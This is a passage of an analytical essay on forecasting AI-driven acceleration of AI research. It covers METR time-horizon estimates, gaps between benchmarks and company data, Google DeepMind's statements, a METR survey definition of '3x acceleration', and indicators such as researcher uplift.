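The same proportional increase in task length can require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, the horizon would grow quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and more slowly after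 it.

Estimates of the time horizon's growth rate are otherwise fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

That is far too little to explain the gap that Naam found between benchmarks and company data. For the same models and an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those implied by Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations suggest.

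Naam's article lists three objections from critics: ECI may be the wrong starting point, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some real tasks are impossible. The last objection matters a great deal at an 80% success threshold, because if nobody can do 15% of delegated tasks, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach it. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, so part of the gap comes from the tasks rather than the agents. Still, the agents' success rates inside OpenAI rose quickly over the same months.

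Forecasts depend on whether the gap between the benchmark and real work is constant or growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by 20 months but speed up just as much. A growing gap would mean that benchmark trends overstate the acceleration, but four months of data from one company are not enough to establish that the gap is growing. METR also finds measurement increasingly difficult, according to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

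Spending more per task can also lengthen horizons. An agent that is allowed to write ten times as much before answering, or to try a task many times, completes longer tasks without a better method. Comparing models at the same cost per task would remove most of this effect.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend. The company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

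A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If problems get harder every year, AI can contribute a large share of the gains while only keeping the pace from falling, as a better tool would in chip research. The company's work may also have changed between the report and the interview. The October report is better evidence about pace than the interview because it compares a measured trend with its own past. It doesn't show what the trend would have been without AI, so it's hard to tell how much AI contributed, whether the trend is flat or steep.

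### A definition of acceleration for forecasters

Forecasters can disagree about acceleration for years if they measure it differently. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to set a single measure for a small survey, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked whether "3x acceleration" would occur before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

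The speedup factor applies to the number of tenfold increases per year. If effective compute had grown tenfold every year from 2018 to 2024, it would have grown a millionfold in total. Fitting that growth into two years would require a thousandfold increase each year, or three tenfold increases a year instead of one.

METR decided when two models are equally good by how an imagined panel of experts would judge their economic value. It rejected perplexity, the usual measure, because perplexity misses reasoning training. The definition is also based on how much more computing power a team with the older methods would have needed if it had about three months to adapt them, since old methods rarely work well at a much larger scale without changes.

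Eight experts on AI forecasting gave the event a median probability of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, gave it 8%. Both groups thought the supply of chips was unlikely to accelerate rapidly. Their answers were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%, when they were asked to suppose that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month. Better scores on day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected those. The percentages mean little with so few people, but the survey did identify evidence that would narrow the disagreement.

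The definition would also count a huge purchase of chips as acceleration. That suits a forecast of AI's overall abilities, but a forecast of AI accelerating AI would need the same question restricted to software progress. METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't settle either version of the question, because there is no agreed way to convert a slope on a benchmark index into effective compute.

### Early signals or measured progress

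| Measure | Delay | What else can move it | How close it is to what a forecast needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher uplift | Weeks | Misjudged speed, code of little value | Needs converting into progress |
| Pretraining loss | Months, until the next model is trained | Larger training runs, stored-up research | Close for pretraining, but omits later training |
| Capability index | Months to a year | New training methods, more chips, choice of benchmarks | Covers the whole model, but mixes software with chips |
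| Task length | Months to a year | Money spent per task, choice of tasks | Shows which research AI could take over |
| Software progress at fixed computing power | Months | Bought data, scale | Closest, but companies rarely publish it |

The argument for early signals is that a capability index could take a year or more to show a modest speed-up, which would be a long wait if gains were compounding. If an index rises 15 points a year and the pace then increases by 30%, the newest model after a year is only 4.5 points above the old trend. For comparison, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 2.5 points below its score to 4.4 above. Uplift changes first, because researchers have to work faster before their models can improve faster. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take 3 to 6 months longer to show up than better methods for later training.

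Uplift is hard to measure well, and benchmarks are a poor substitute. A July report by METR notes that most AI research benchmarks either have no human score for comparison or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. Agents may also do well on textbook problems but be unable to improve the highly optimised methods used at leading companies.

Converting uplift into an overall speed-up is another weakness, because two informed people can start from nearly the same uplift and reach forecasts that differ by a factor of two. With its weight of 0.55, Greenblatt's formula gives an overall speed-up of 3.9 for the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report. Cotra links an uplift of about 10 with a speed-up of only 2, because she counts training compute separately and allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

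Measured progress avoids this problem because it already reflects every bottleneck, including slow experiments, poor judgement and useless code. Cotra describes a test of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. The test requires overall progress to be, or be expected to be, twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more chips. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic has told investors that it may do so imminently. Their disagreement, despite the stated threshold, suggests that the difficult part is determining whether AI caused the speedup.

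Besides how researchers divide their time, companies could easily report the share of research spending that goes to computing power instead of staff, which would help with attribution. Todd also suggests tracking the price of computing power, which should rise if better methods make each chip more useful faster than factories can supply new ones. But customer demand for AI products also raises it.

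Uplift and measured software progress are most informative together. If uplift doubled over a year while software progress at fixed computing power stayed at the same pace, ideas would be getting harder to find about as fast as AI was adding labour, and the feedback would be weak. If a small rise in uplift came with steadily faster software progress, r_cog would probably be near or above 1. Anthropic has published some data on uplift, and OpenAI has published some on both, but neither has published the two side by side for the same months.
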